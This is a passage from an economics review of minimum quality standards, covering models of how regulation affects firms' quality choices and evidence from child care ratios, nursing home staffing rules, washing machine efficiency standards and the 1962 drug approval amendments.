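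The effect occurs only if the weaker firm would cut its quality when the leader improves. Pezzino's figures for two firms whose products differ only in quality suggest that this happens under quantity competition, where the weaker firm cuts its quality by about 0.22 for each unit the leader adds. Garella's effect should therefore appear there even without brand loyalty. Under price competition, the weaker firm raises its quality by about 0.05 for each unit the leader adds, so a floor at its current quality would never restrict it. Laufer and colleagues' result for AI also involves a weak floor, but the harm comes through a supply chain rather than through a competitor's response to the leader's quality.

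In Garella's model, the leading firm knows exactly what its research will achieve. McCannon (2018), in *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation*, makes the outcome uncertain, in a market where products differ only in quality. A floor raises the expected quality of the worse product. Under conditions McCannon considers reasonable, it also lowers the expected quality of the better one by weakening entrepreneurs' incentive to innovate, and average quality can then fall. If McCannon is right, the finding that a moderate floor improves the better product depends partly on the assumption that firms get the quality they pay for.

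### Rules that change after an innovation

The analysis so far assumes that the law sets the floor once and keeps it there. In practice, a regulator can tighten a standard when it sees that compliance has become cheaper. A firm that foresees this expects to spend part of its gains from a breakthrough on meeting a stricter rule. Maxwell's *Minimum quality standards as a barrier to innovation* (1998) is part of this debate. In *Quality Choice, Sales Restriction and the Mode of Competition*, Boccard and Wauthy (2006) list it with Scarpa's article among the works that cast doubt on Ronnen's favourable conclusion about welfare.

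Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models this problem for environmental rules. A regulator announces a standard, firms do research to make compliance cheaper, and the regulator then revises the standard based on what they have achieved. A firm with no competitors always has a reason to hold back its research. A firm with competitors also has a reason to do more, because a stricter standard may hurt its competitors more than it hurts the firm itself.

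A hypothetical example shows both incentives. Suppose the price is 100 minus the number of units sold, each unit costs 10 to make, and a standard of strictness x adds x to that cost. Research can cut the added cost to 0.4x. A monopolist facing a standard of 10 earns 1,600 without the research and 1,849 with it, a gain of 249. If the regulator responds to the research by raising the standard to 20, the monopolist earns 1,681, a gain of only 81.

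Now suppose two firms compete on quantity and only one does the research. At a standard of 10, that firm earns 711 without the research and 940 with it. Raising the standard to 20 increases its profit to 982, while the profit of its rival, which still pays the full cost of compliance, falls from 608 to 374. The innovator therefore wants a stricter rule, but only because its research cut the cost of compliance by more than half. If the research had cut that cost by exactly half, the innovator would earn the same under either standard, and with a smaller cut it would earn less under the stricter one.

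Puller gives real examples of both incentives. California adopted requirements for zero-emission cars in 1990, then relaxed the schedule several times because few cars that met them were commercially feasible. Some advocates of the rules accused carmakers of suppressing fuel-cell technology to discourage regulation. By contrast, the chemical company DuPont was a leader in alternatives to CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, and planned to stop making CFCs ahead of schedule. Some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation and hurt rivals that had no good substitute. These examples don't prove a motive, since a firm may also innovate slowly because the technology is hard, or quickly because it expects a ban anyway.

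Puller concludes that a regulator who can't promise to keep a standard unchanged may get more clean technology from competing firms than one who can. His theory doesn't establish which incentive is stronger in general, but it suggests that research is most likely to be discouraged when one firm dominates an industry or when a new rule would cost all firms the same to meet.

A leading firm can also influence a floor before the regulator sets it. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998), in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, study two firms whose products differ only in quality. If the better firm can commit to a quality before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker floor and welfare is lower than if the firm could not commit.

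The price-competition market of the previous section produces this effect. In that market, the best floor is the strictest one the low-quality firm can survive, about 0.096, and the leader responds with a quality of 0.264. Suppose the leader instead commits to 0.240 before the floor is set. The two products would then be closer together and competition tougher, so the low-quality firm could survive a floor of only 0.094. The leader's profit would rise by about 1%, and welfare would fall from 74.1 to 70.9 thousandths, still above the 69.2 with no rule. But the prospect of regulation would have made the leader's product worse, since it would have sold a quality of 0.2533 if nobody had planned a floor.

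Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell conclude in the published version of *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* that corporate self-regulation may bring less social benefit than its public image suggests. They also warn against long delays once a legislature has called for standards, since a delay gives the leader time to commit. A firm's voluntary standard, even one stricter than current law, may therefore be an attempt to shape the next law. Lyon and Maxwell (2016) add in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that firms have a reason to hesitate before doing more than the law requires. Doing so may prevent new legislation, but if it doesn't, regulators may demand more from a firm that has shown it can do more.

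### Can strict rules encourage innovation?

*Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), by Michael Porter and Claes van der Linde, makes the best-known argument that strict standards can lead firms to innovate. They regarded pollution as a sign of waste. They argued that managers have limited time and information, so they overlook cheaper ways of working until a demanding rule makes them look. A well-designed rule sets a goal, leaves firms to choose the method, and can prompt innovations that repay part or even all of the cost of compliance. This idea became known as the Porter hypothesis.

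Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995) that firms don't often miss profitable improvements, and that most environmental rules cost more than they save. The disagreement is mainly about whether firms already do what is best for them. In every model in this section they do, so a rule can't reveal a profitable improvement that a firm had missed. The models deserve less weight if managers often miss such improvements.

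Puller's model gives the Porter hypothesis some support without assuming that firms overlook profitable innovations. A firm may do more research under a demanding rule because the rule costs its competitors more than it costs the firm. This benefits the innovator, but it doesn't necessarily produce the gains to the industry or the country that Porter and van der Linde had in mind.

Later tests have supported the modest form of the hypothesis better than the ambitious one. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), compared American manufacturing industries over time and found that higher spending on compliance led to higher spending on research, but saw little sign that it led to more patents. Paul Lanoie and colleagues, in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (2011), used a survey of about 4,200 manufacturing sites in seven rich countries.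 Sites under stricter policy did more environmental research, and sites that did more of this research had better business results, but the gain was too small to offset the direct cost of the policy.

These studies measure research across whole industries or sites, and much of it is research into compliance. Total research could rise because firms spend more on meeting a rule, even if the best firm spends less on exceeding it. The evidence counts against the view that strict rules generally suppress research, but it doesn't test Garella's claim about the best firm.

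## Staffing minimums in child care and nursing homes

American states limit how many children one adult may look after in a child care centre, and most also set minimum nursing hours per nursing home resident. The rules cover staffing because inspectors can count carers more easily than they can judge care. They differ between states and change at different times, so economists can compare providers under different rules. They have found that stricter child care rules close some centres and that some nursing homes fill the required hours with cheaper workers. There is also some evidence that the best-staffed nursing homes reduce their staffing.

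### Child care centres that close

A stricter ratio of staff to children costs the same everywhere, but parents differ in what they can pay. Suppose a carer costs a centre $40,000 a year. Cutting the number of babies she may care for from five to four raises the cost per baby from $8,000 to $10,000. A centre in a rich suburb can raise its fee by $2,000 and probably keep most of its families, some of whom will like the extra attention. In a poorer town, many parents would turn to a grandmother or a neighbour, and the centre might not fill enough places to stay open.

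Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, used data that followed individual child care centres and local markets over time. They found that regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in lower-income markets, and raised the quality of care, especially in higher-income markets.

States that choose strict rules may differ from other states in ways that also affect child care, such as income or the number of working mothers. Hotz and Xiao therefore compared each state with itself at other dates and, where the data allowed, each centre with itself, and they removed changes that affected the whole country. A permanent difference between Massachusetts and Mississippi can't produce their result, but a change that coincides with the rule can. If legislators tighten ratios when local incomes are rising, for example, an improvement that richer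 parents would have paid for anyway may look like an effect of the rule. Hotz and Xiao claim only to mitigate this problem.

*Effect of Child Care Regulations on Child Care Markets*, a set of research slides, compares areas on either side of state borders, where different rules apply. Families and wages on the two sides are often alike, so a difference in the number of centres is easier to attribute to the rules. The comparison is less reliable if parents drive across the border for child care.

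The slides also explain why the effect on supply could be positive or negative. Stricter ratios improve the service, which attracts parents, but they also raise costs, which drives some centres out and pushes some parents towards other kinds of care. This shift to other care complicates any finding about quality. If a below-average centre closes, the average quality of the remaining centres rises even if none of them has improved. The children who leave may end up in uninspected care in a neighbour's home, which the average doesn't include.

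Chipty and Witte (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations*, used data on individual centres in a nationally representative sample of markets and found that minimum standards make exit more likely in certain markets. When very high standards push out high-quality centres, both the average quality in a market and the quality of its best centre can fall. One plausible reason these centres leave is that they already pay for more staff than their neighbours, and parents have less reason to pay extra for them once the law makes the neighbours more similar.

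Chipty and Witte found that when no centres leave the market, standards can raise both the average and the best quality. Some of the better centres improved too, presumably to stay ahead of rivals forced to improve, as in Ronnen's model. These results are fairly consistent with those of Hotz and Xiao, since one would expect quality to rise least in poor markets that lose centres. But Chipty and Witte blame "excessively high" standards for the bad cases, and legislators may not learn that a standard is excessive until good centres start to close.

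### A new floor in New Mexico and Vermont

Nursing homes show in more detail how providers already above a minimum respond. American homes employ three kinds of nursing staff: registered nurses, who have the most training; licensed practical nurses, who have less; and nurse aides, who do most of the daily care and need only 75 hours of training. A 1987 federal law requires homes to have a registered or licensed practical nurse on duty at all times, and a registered nurse for at least eight hours a day. Beyond that, it requires only "sufficient" staff. By 2004, 40 states had added their own rules on total staffing.

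*The Impact of Minimum Quality Standard Regulations on Nursing Home Staffing* (Bowblis and Ghattas, 2016) studies two states that introduced minimums for total nursing hours. New Mexico began to require 2.5 hours of nursing care per resident per day in August 2000, and Vermont began to require 3.0 hours in December 2001. The average home already provided 2.8 hours in New Mexico and 3.3 in Vermont. State agencies imposed both rules at short notice, so homes had little time to adjust beforehand, and their earlier staffing shows roughly what they would choose without a minimum for total hours.

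Bowblis and Ghattas sorted 114 homes by their average staffing before the rule. One group was below the new minimum, a second was at the minimum or up to 10% above it, and a third was more than 10% above it. The second group served as the comparison because it had no need to change and no large surplus to cut, and its staffing didn't change measurably. The table gives the changes in the other two groups relative to the second. Asterisks mark estimates that differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

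| | Below the floor | Up to 10% above | More than 10% above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of homes | 46 | 22 | 46 |
| Homes that closed within four years | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Daily hours per resident before the rule, relative to the floor | about 0.2 below | slightly above | about 0.9 above |
| Change in daily hours per resident | +0.31* | comparison | −0.30* |
| Change in licensed nurses' share of hours (points) | −4.3* | comparison | +0.5 |
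| Change in share of staff on outside contracts (points) | −1.1 | comparison | −1.9 |
| Change in residents developing contractures (points) | −2.2 | comparison | −7.7 |
| Change in residents newly under physical restraint (points) | −3.0 | comparison | −5.0* |

Homes below the legal minimum added about 19 minutes of nursing per resident per day, while the best-staffed homes cut about 18 minutes. Because the two groups are almost the same size, average staffing across all the homes that stayed open rose by only about half a minute per resident per day, counting each home equally. The minimum closed more than half of the gap between the two groups. The best-staffed homes stayed well above the minimum, and they seem to have cut nurses on outside contracts before their own employees.

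*Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) found a similar pattern in California and Ohio when those states tightened existing rules. Total nursing hours per resident rose by 5% on average. According to Bowblis and Ghattas's summary, the quarter of homes with the fewest staff added both registered nurses and aides, while the quarter with the most staff cut aides.

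The staffing cuts at the best-staffed homes fit the models in which the leader earns less from quality once its rival improves, but they could have other causes. Homes in the same town hire from the same pool of workers, so a rush to recruit aides could raise the cost of aides for every home. Chance could also explain the cuts. A home that happened to be unusually well staffed in the years Bowblis and Ghattas used to sort homes would tend to drift back down even without a rule, and an understaffed one would tend to drift up.

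Bowblis and Ghattas give some evidence against this last explanation. Staffing was flat in all three groups before the rules, and the results were similar when they sorted the homes by a single earlier survey. They also compared the homes with others in Nebraska, Rhode Island, Utah and upstate New York, where no staffing rule changed. In that comparison, the best-staffed homes cut 0.21 hours and the understaffed ones added 0.38, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero. The differences are clear only when the homes are compared with the middle group in New Mexico and Vermont. Chen and Grabowski also used states without rule changes as a control, so their finding about the top quarter gives some independent support. Together, the studies make it likely that some well-staffed homes reduced staffing, though the size of the cut is uncertain.

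Fewer nursing hours didn't lead to visibly worse care. In the best-staffed homes, physical restraints and contractures (the shortening of muscles and other soft tissue when nobody stretches a resident's limbs) became less common, which Bowblis and Ghattas call contrary to expectations. The result for contractures is weak, and it loses significance if each state has its own time trend. The homes below the floor, which had added staff, showed no significant improvement on any of the four measures of care.

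### Meeting the total with cheaper staff

A rule on total hours counts an hour from an aide the same as an hour from a registered nurse. Suppose licensed nurses provide 0.8 of a home's 2.4 hours per resident, or 33%. If the home adds 0.31 hours by hiring only aides, the licensed share falls to 30%. That drop of nearly four points is close to the 4.3-point drop that Bowblis and Ghattas measured in homes below the minimum. Hiring aides could therefore explain most of the measured drop, even if no home dismissed a nurse.

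In New Mexico, though, homes below the floor seem to have cut about four minutes of registered nursing per resident per day while their total hours rose. Homes below the floor in Vermont added about six minutes. Both estimates are only marginally significant, and Bowblis and Ghattas don't know why the states differed. If the New Mexico figure is right, a rule meant to improve nursing reduced the time residents had with the best-trained nurses. Total nursing hours, which the rule covered, still went up, so the rule didn't backfire in the strict sense. But for a resident with a complicated illness, the lost nursing time may matter more than the extra time with aides.

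Chen and Grabowski found the same shift towards aides in California and Ohio. They also found that homes cut indirect-care staff, whom the rules did not cover. Even so, inspectors issued fewer citations for severe deficiencies, and some health conditions that need intensive nursing improved, so the extra hours seem to have done some good despite the cheaper mix of staff. The evidence on California is mixed, however. According to Bowblis and Ghattas, the state's 1999 law raised the minimum from 2.7 to 3.2 hours, which left nearly three-quarters of homes below it. Those homes added staff, but researchers who compared them with homes that already complied found no effect on other measures of quality.

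Some of the disagreement may come from treating all staffing minimums as one kind of rule. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?* examines two kinds separately, using a national panel of nursing homes from 1996 to 2005. Raising the minimum for licensed nurses by half an hour per resident per day improved patient care quality by 25%, mainly because low-quality homes improved to meet the new standard. Raising the minimum for direct-care staff had no significant effect on quality, possibly because homes found ways around the rule.

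Homes in New Mexico and Vermont provided just under one hour of licensed nursing per resident per day, so adding half an hour would increase it by about half. To get the 25% gain, a legislature would have to pay for some of the most expensive staff. A minimum for total hours costs less, partly because homes can meet it with aides, which may also explain why it achieves less.

### Do nursing homes close?

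Only ten of the 114 homes in New Mexico and Vermont closed in the four years after the rules took effect. Four had been below the floor, one had been in the middle group and five had been well above it, and differences this small could easily arise by chance. Five of the ten belonged to hospitals, and hospital-based homes had faced a change in payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, in 1998. Only five of the 106 homes that didn't belong to hospitals closed. A study of this size couldn't detect whether the rule had pushed one or two homes out of business.

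Homes below the floor may also have been able to afford more nurses. Bowblis and Ghattas suggest that these homes, which were more often for-profit, had kept staffing low to increase profits and could cover part of the cost of new nurses by spending less on other things.

A study covering more years reached a similar conclusion. In the March 2026 issue of *Health Affairs*, Rachel Werner, Xinwei Chen, Norma Coe and Andrew Olenski studied state staffing mandates from 2010 to 2023. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, they found that the mandates increased staffing with minimal effects on homes' finances and closures.

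This result is much milder than the one for child care, perhaps partly because nursing home residents have fewer alternatives. Parents can often turn to relatives when a child care centre raises its fees, but this is harder for a person with dementia who needs help day and night. However, public insurance pays for many nursing home residents. In New Mexico and Vermont, about two-thirds of residents were on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. Homes can't charge those residents more to cover extra nurses, so a high enough staffing minimum could still close homes if governments didn't fund it.

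A nursing home closure isn't always bad for residents. In his job-market paper, Olenski found that closures of non-profit homes, which tend to be better, bring no improvement in survival. Outcomes also differ between areas with plenty of other homes and areas where access to care is declining. Residents may benefit when a bad home closes near better ones, but if a good home closes in a remote county, they may have nowhere as good to go. The finding about non-profits recalls Chipty and Witte's warning about good child care centres. Both suggest that regulators should look at which providers leave as well as how many.

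Olenski then built a model to estimate how Medicaid's payment rate affects how many nursing homes stay open and where they are. A state that fears closures could combine a staffing minimum with higher payments, at a cost to taxpayers. Bowblis and Ghattas note that states often tighten staffing rules without fully funding them, which lowers homes' profits.

### The federal rule that never took effect

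In 2023, the Biden administration proposed national staffing minimums for nursing homes for the first time. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, a study the government commissioned from the research firm Abt Associates found that homes with more hours from registered nurses and aides had better ratings, while extra hours from licensed practical nurses appeared to make no difference. The proposal therefore set minimums of 0.55 hours for registered nurses and 2.45 for aides, and none for licensed practical nurses.

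Separate minimums prevent the main cost saving seen in New Mexico, because a home can't use aides to meet the minimum for registered nurses. But licensed practical nurses count towards neither minimum, so a home could still cut their hours to help pay for the staff it must hire. The final rule, issued in 2024, narrowed this gap by requiring a further 0.48 hours from any kind of nursing staff, for a total of 3.48. It also required a registered nurse on site at all times. Altarum's *Nursing Home Staffing Shortages and the New Federal Nursing Home Standards* checked 14,628 homes against the separate minimums. Its preliminary analysis found that the extra 0.48 hours made little difference to the results, so the minimums for registered nurses and aides were the demanding part of the rule.

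No home ever had to meet these requirements. A federal judge in Texas struck down the hourly minimums and the round-the-clock nurse requirement in April 2025. That July, Congress barred the government from enforcing them until autumn 2034, and in December the administration repealed them. Senator Ron Wyden has since introduced a bill that would restore minimum staffing requirements, with a registered nurse on site at all times and permanent funding for inspections and enforcement. Penn LDI reports that the bill faces stiff opposition from the industry and from Republicans.

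Research on state mandates only partly weakens the argument that national minimums would close many homes. The federal total was higher than the minimums in New Mexico, Vermont and California, which ranged from 2.5 to 3.2 hours, and higher than the 3.3 hours that the average Vermont home provided before the state had a rule. A national minimum at that level would probably require more hiring than the state minimums did, and homes across the country would be looking for the same nurses at the same time.

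## Energy efficiency standards for appliances

A laboratory can measure how much electricity an appliance uses, so an efficiency standard, unlike a staffing minimum, can apply directly to the quality the government wants to improve. Critics of the American standards expected manufacturers to drop their cheapest machines and poorer buyers to pay more. After the government tightened the standard for washing machines in 2004 and 2007, basic machines became about 30% more efficient and their average price did not rise. Better machines became cheaper over the same years, but it is less clear how much of that fall the standards caused.

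### How the standards work

A 1975 law introduced national efficiency tests, labels and targets. In 1987, Congress set the first minimum standards for some household appliances and told the Department of Energy to update them periodically. According to *Do energy efficiency standards hurt consumers?* (Brucal and Roberts, 2017), the rules had come to cover about 60 kinds of equipment, which together used about 90% of household energy. A standard applies only to machines that firms make or import once it takes effect, so shops may go on selling older stock.

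Energy Star is a voluntary label for machines that are much more efficient than the minimum standard requires. For washers, both the standard and the label use the "modified energy factor", which is the drum's volume in cubic feet divided by the kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity needed to wash and dry one load. A washer with a three-cubic-foot drum uses 3 kWh per load if its factor is 1.0 and about 2.4 kWh if its factor is 1.26.

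| In force from | Washers: legal minimum | Washers: label | Refrigerators: legal minimum | Refrigerators: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | older measure | 1.26 | 30% better than in 1993 | 10% better than the minimum |
| 2004 | 1.04 | 1.42 | no change | 15% better |
| 2007 | 1.26 | 1.72 | no change | no change |
| 2008 | no change | no change | no change | 20% better |
| 2009 | no change | 1.80 | no change | no change |
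| 2011 | 1.26, plus a limit on water | 2.00 | no change | no change |

### Washing machines before and after

Spurlock and Fujita (2022), in *Equity implications of market structure and appliance energy efficiency regulation*, used monthly sales data from American retailers for 2002 to 2008 and matched individual models to records of their energy use. They sorted the washers into a basic group with energy factors below 1.42, a middle group that lost the label in 2007, and a top group efficient enough to keep it throughout. The table gives average prices in 2011 dollars, with average energy factors in brackets.

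| | 2002–03 | 2004–06 | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic washers | $542 (0.99) | $509 (1.22) | $490 (1.29) |
| Washers that lost the label in 2007 | $1,202 (1.58) | $814 (1.56) | $564 (1.57) |
| Most efficient washers | $1,304 (2.00) | $1,125 (2.04) | $889 (2.19) |
| All washers | $628 (1.12) | $664 (1.51) | $646 (1.84) |

The average price fell in every group but rose slightly for washers as a whole, because the better groups made up a growing share of the models on sale. Most of the basic group's improvement came in 2004, when manufacturers brought it almost to the 2007 minimum, so the second tightening required little more of them.

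The small drop in the basic group's price could be chance, since Spurlock and Fujita's estimates allow for a rise of up to $30 after the 2004 change and another $29 after the 2007 one. But the average basic washer's electricity use fell from 841 kWh a year at the start of the period to 421 at the end, which saves $420 over ten years at ten cents per kWh. The true saving may be smaller, because electricity use halved on this measure while the energy factor, which counts different things, improved by only 30%. Even half the saving would be several times the largest likely price rise.

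Buyers of the most efficient machines probably gained more clearly than Spurlock and Fujita concluded. Average electricity use in that group rose from 183 to 199 kWh a year because the drums got bigger. Spurlock and Fujita put the extra running cost at $183 over ten years, but an extra 16 kWh a year at ten cents per kWh comes to $16 over that period.

### Prices of the same machine

Average prices change both because shops reprice the machines they already sell and because they replace them with others. In *Appliance Efficiency Standards and Price Discrimination*, Spurlock (2013) separated the two effects by following individual models for a year before and after each tightening of the washer standards. She compared washers with clothes dryers and room air conditioners, whose standards did not change.

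The average price of washers on sale did not clearly change when new standards took effect in 2004 and 2007. The price of a given model fell by $37 in 2004, or by $35 relative to dryers and $73 relative to air conditioners. In 2007 it fell by $13, and the drop relative to dryers was too small to distinguish from chance. After both dates, prices of existing models also began to fall faster from month to month.

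Brucal and Roberts built a price index for the same purpose. Suppose a shop stocks two washers and sells equal numbers of each model it carries. One drops from $600 to $588 and the other from $400 to $396, while a new model arrives at $700. The average price rises from $500 to $561, but the two older models are about 1.5% cheaper, and the index includes only that fall. Brucal and Roberts chained these changes from month to month and corrected for the roughly one-tenth of its price that a washer loses in its first year. They treated the rest of the change in average price as a change in quality, which assumes that a more expensive machine is a better one.

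On this index, the price of a washer of constant quality fell by $464 between 2002 and 2011. Brucal and Roberts estimate that buyers gained $474 per washer, slightly more than the price cut, because some people used the savings to buy a better machine. Both figures include the effects of changes that had nothing to do with the standards.

### Why a stricter minimum could make washers cheaper

Ronnen's model of two firms competing on price predicts much of this pattern. In the model, the gap in quality narrows, and the better product improves but becomes cheaper. The basic washers' average energy factor rose by 0.30 and the top group's by 0.19, so the gap between them narrowed from 1.01 to 0.90. The price gap shrank much more, from $762 to $399.

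Washer makers each sell a range of machines, though, and Spurlock tested a model in which a single seller does the same. Suppose a manufacturer has one keen buyer, who values each point of efficiency at $20, for every two thrifty buyers, who value each point at $10. Adding *e* points to a bare machine costs *e*²/2 dollars. The manufacturer makes the most profit by selling a 20-point machine for $350 more than a bare one and a 5-point machine for $50 more. Thrifty buyers would pay more than the cost of adding 10 points, but a basic model that good would tempt keen buyers away from the expensive one.

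Now suppose the law requires at least 8 points. The basic machine sells for $80, and the manufacturer has to cut the price of the 20-point machine to $320 to keep its keen buyers, who save $30 on an unchanged product. Thrifty buyers pay more for the basic machine, but it is worth exactly that much more to them. The manufacturer's profit on the three sales falls from $225 to $216.

The theory depends on manufacturers having some power over prices. This fits the washer market, where six manufacturers held a combined share of over 90%. According to Spurlock and Fujita, furnace makers described the same mechanism to the Department of Energy. They feared that a very strict standard would make basic and premium furnaces too similar and erode mark-ups on the premium ones.

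Spurlock tested the model on washers just above the bottom of the market. If firms had no power over prices, these washers should have stayed at the same price or become more expensive as buyers moved up from the banned models. If firms had been holding back their basic machines to protect the premium ones, these washers should have become cheaper. She divided washers into fifths by electricity use. In 2004, the price of a given model in the second-least efficient fifth fell by $96, or $91 relative to dryers, the largest drop of any group.

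Both theories predicted that the price of the least efficient machines would rise, but it also fell, by $60 in 2004. Shops clearing old stock may explain part of this drop, although few washers below the new minimum remained on sale after January 2004.

Compliance may also have cost very little. Many models disappeared in the month before the 2004 standard and returned the month after with model numbers that differed by only one or two characters, apparently with small internal changes. If the improvements were that cheap, Spurlock's model would explain why manufacturers had not already made them, because a better basic machine would have reduced their sales of premium machines.

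Brucal and Roberts doubt that competition between manufacturers explains the lower prices. They found that a washer's price falls when its maker introduces newer models. When the average age of the maker's other washers drops from 16 months to 9, the price is about 5% lower. The age of other manufacturers' washers made no clear difference. They conclude that stricter standards forced firms to renew their ranges and that the new models then undercut the firms' own older ones. This fits a manufacturer managing its own range better than it fits Ronnen's model of two rival firms. It also goes against the worry that a minimum standard slows innovation.

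### Withdrawn models and the people who wanted them

An efficiency standard bans some machines by design, and average prices can hide the loss to buyers who wanted them. The average price of basic washers could stay flat even if the cheapest one cost $250 before the rule and $320 after it. Sales records also leave out people who kept an old machine or went to a launderette because of the rule.

The evidence suggests that the loss was small. Shops sold 158 basic models in 2002–03 and 164 in 2007–08. Some buyers complained that the rules pushed them towards front-loading washers, which can grow mould, but by the end of this period every basic model was a top-loader. The top group, which had contained only front-loaders, came to include some top-loaders. Spurlock and Fujita also cite a study of five kinds of appliance in which *Consumer Reports* ratings did not worsen under stricter standards.

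A person who does a quarter as much laundry as the label assumes would save $105 over ten years with the more efficient washer instead of $420, and might reasonably have chosen the less efficient one if it were cheaper. But many people don't choose their washer. In a 2009 survey, 60% of households at or below the poverty line rented their homes, and 87% of the poor tenants with a washer paid for the electricity it used. A landlord who doesn't pay the bill has little reason to buy an efficient machine, so a minimum standard can give these tenants a more efficient one than the landlord would have chosen.

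Washers may be an unusually favourable case for minimum standards. The least efficient washers tend to be the cheapest, so a minimum mainly improves the machines that poorer households use. Expensive refrigerators, by contrast, use more energy than cheap ones, probably because they are larger. Studies have found that fuel economy standards for cars fall more heavily on poorer people, especially after accounting for the effect on used cars.

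### Trends that might have happened anyway

Spurlock and Fujita compared washers only with earlier washers, so any market trend could look like an effect of the standards. Such a trend could have been large in the top group. Retailers in their data sold 22,000 of these washers in 2002–03 and 2.9 million in 2007–08, and Whirlpool, General Electric and Electrolux entered a market that had been largely European and Korean. Mass production and new competitors could have lowered prices in this group without any change in the minimum standard.

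Comparisons with other appliances help only partly. Between 2003 and 2007, the average price rose 27% for dryers and 10% for washers but fell 6% for room air conditioners, so the increase for washers looks small next to dryers and large next to air conditioners. Brucal and Roberts's index raises a similar difficulty. The table gives the index's average monthly change, in percent, over roughly a year around each date.

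| | Washers | Refrigerators | Room air conditioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the 2004 changes | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| 2004: new washer minimum, new labels for both | −1.7 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Year after | +0.3 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| 2007: new washer minimum and label | −1.8 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| 2008: new refrigerator label | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.0 |

Washer prices fell fastest when the washer rules changed. But refrigerator prices fell almost as fast in 2007, when no refrigerator rule changed, and more slowly in 2008, when the refrigerator label changed. Brucal and Roberts suggest that manufacturers redesigning their washers renewed their refrigerators at the same time to spread the cost, and they found that the same firms did tend to introduce both together. If so, comparing the two appliances understates the effect of the standards, but if something else lowered both prices, the comparison correctly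 removes its effect. The comparison gives an extra fall in washer prices of 1.2 percentage points a month, which would come to about 13% over a year. The matching estimates for quality were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The sudden jump in the efficiency of basic washers in 2004 is much easier to attribute to the rule, so there is good evidence that the standard did not backfire. The evidence on welfare is incomplete because Brucal and Roberts did not measure manufacturers' profits, which both theories predict will fall, or the benefit of lower pollution.

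### Labels and bunching

The Energy Star requirements changed on the same days as the washer minimum, and the label gives firms a separate reason to improve their best machines. A manufacturer that wanted an Energy Star washer in 2007 had to reach a factor of 1.72 whatever the legal minimum was. Some of the improvement attributed to the minimum under Ronnen's theory may therefore be due to the label.

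A label with a single threshold can also distort what firms make. Suppose the law allows a refrigerator 500 kWh a year and the label requires 15% less, or 425. A model that uses 430 gets no label, and one that uses 410 gets the same label as one that uses 425. Manufacturers then have a reason to stop improving a model once it uses 425, or to leave it at 500. Spurlock and Fujita cite Sébastien Houde's finding that the market's response to the stricter refrigerator label of 2008 was consistent with firms sorting buyers by price, as in Spurlock's model.

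Washers show little sign of bunching at the label's threshold. In 2002 and 2003, a factor of 1.26 was enough to earn the label, but hardly any model sold had a factor between 1.26 and 1.42. In 2007–08, the top group averaged 2.19, far above the threshold of 1.72. Basic washers did cluster just above the legal minimum of 1.26, with an average of 1.29.

Losing the label can't explain most of the price drop in the middle group. Those washers became $388 cheaper in 2004, when they still had the label, and another $251 cheaper in 2007, when they lost it.

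### Loosening the rules as a test

In May 2025, the Department of Energy proposed repealing or loosening dozens of its efficiency rules, including some for household appliances. If any of these changes take effect, economists can check whether the earlier patterns reverse. If manufacturers had been keeping basic models inefficient to protect premium sales, basic models should become less efficient and premium ones more expensive. If the critics are right, cheaper basic models should return and the price of premium models should barely change. Changing the minimum but not the label would also let economists separate the effects of the two rules, which the 2004 and 2007 changes did not.

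A lack of change soon after a repeal would be weak evidence for either side. Manufacturers have already paid to develop the efficient designs, and they may not want to bring back old ones that a later government could ban again.

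## Approval requirements for drugs and medical devices

Economists have a longer record of loosened minimum standards to study in medicine than in appliances. Since the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved hundreds of types of medical device into lighter regulatory classes. Congress tightened the standard for drugs in 1962, barring every new drug from the market until its maker had shown that it worked. Far fewer new drugs appeared afterward, while the looser rules for devices led to more patents and more firms. The evidence on harm is less clear, but some low-risk devices may have become safer once they no longer needed approval.

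### What proof costs

An approval requirement is a minimum standard that a firm must prove its product meets before selling it. Showing that a drug or implant works can take years of trials, and the cost is much the same whether the product has a thousand buyers or a million.

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need little more than registration. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites average FDA-related costs of $24 million for Class II and $75 million for Class III. The figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which had some reason to overstate their costs.

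Suppose a firm could develop a better contact lens for $30 million and earn $10 million a year from it for ten years, until a newer design replaces it. Ignoring interest, the project makes $70 million if the lens needs no approval. Class II clearance costs $24 million and delays the launch by about ten months, which loses another $8 million, and the project still makes $38 million. Class III approval costs $75 million, so the firm drops the project because it would lose $5 million even if approval took no time.

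The quality of the lens played no part in that decision, since an equally good lens with twice the sales would make $95 million under the Class III rules and go ahead. A fixed approval cost therefore keeps out products with small markets, whether they are good or bad. It also protects firms already selling from competition. If the new lens would have lowered the price of the existing one by $5, and people buy two million pairs of the existing lens each year, they pay its maker an extra $10 million a year.

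### The 1962 drug amendments

Before 1962 the FDA could block a new drug only if the maker had not shown that it was safe, and it had at most 180 days to decide. Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on a different complaint, that companies were selling slight variants of old drugs at high prices with exaggerated claims. Doctors chose the drugs but did not pay for them, so they had little reason to be sceptical. His bill might have failed without thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but some American doctors had received it for testing.

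The amendments required proof that a drug did what its maker claimed. They also removed the 180-day limit and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

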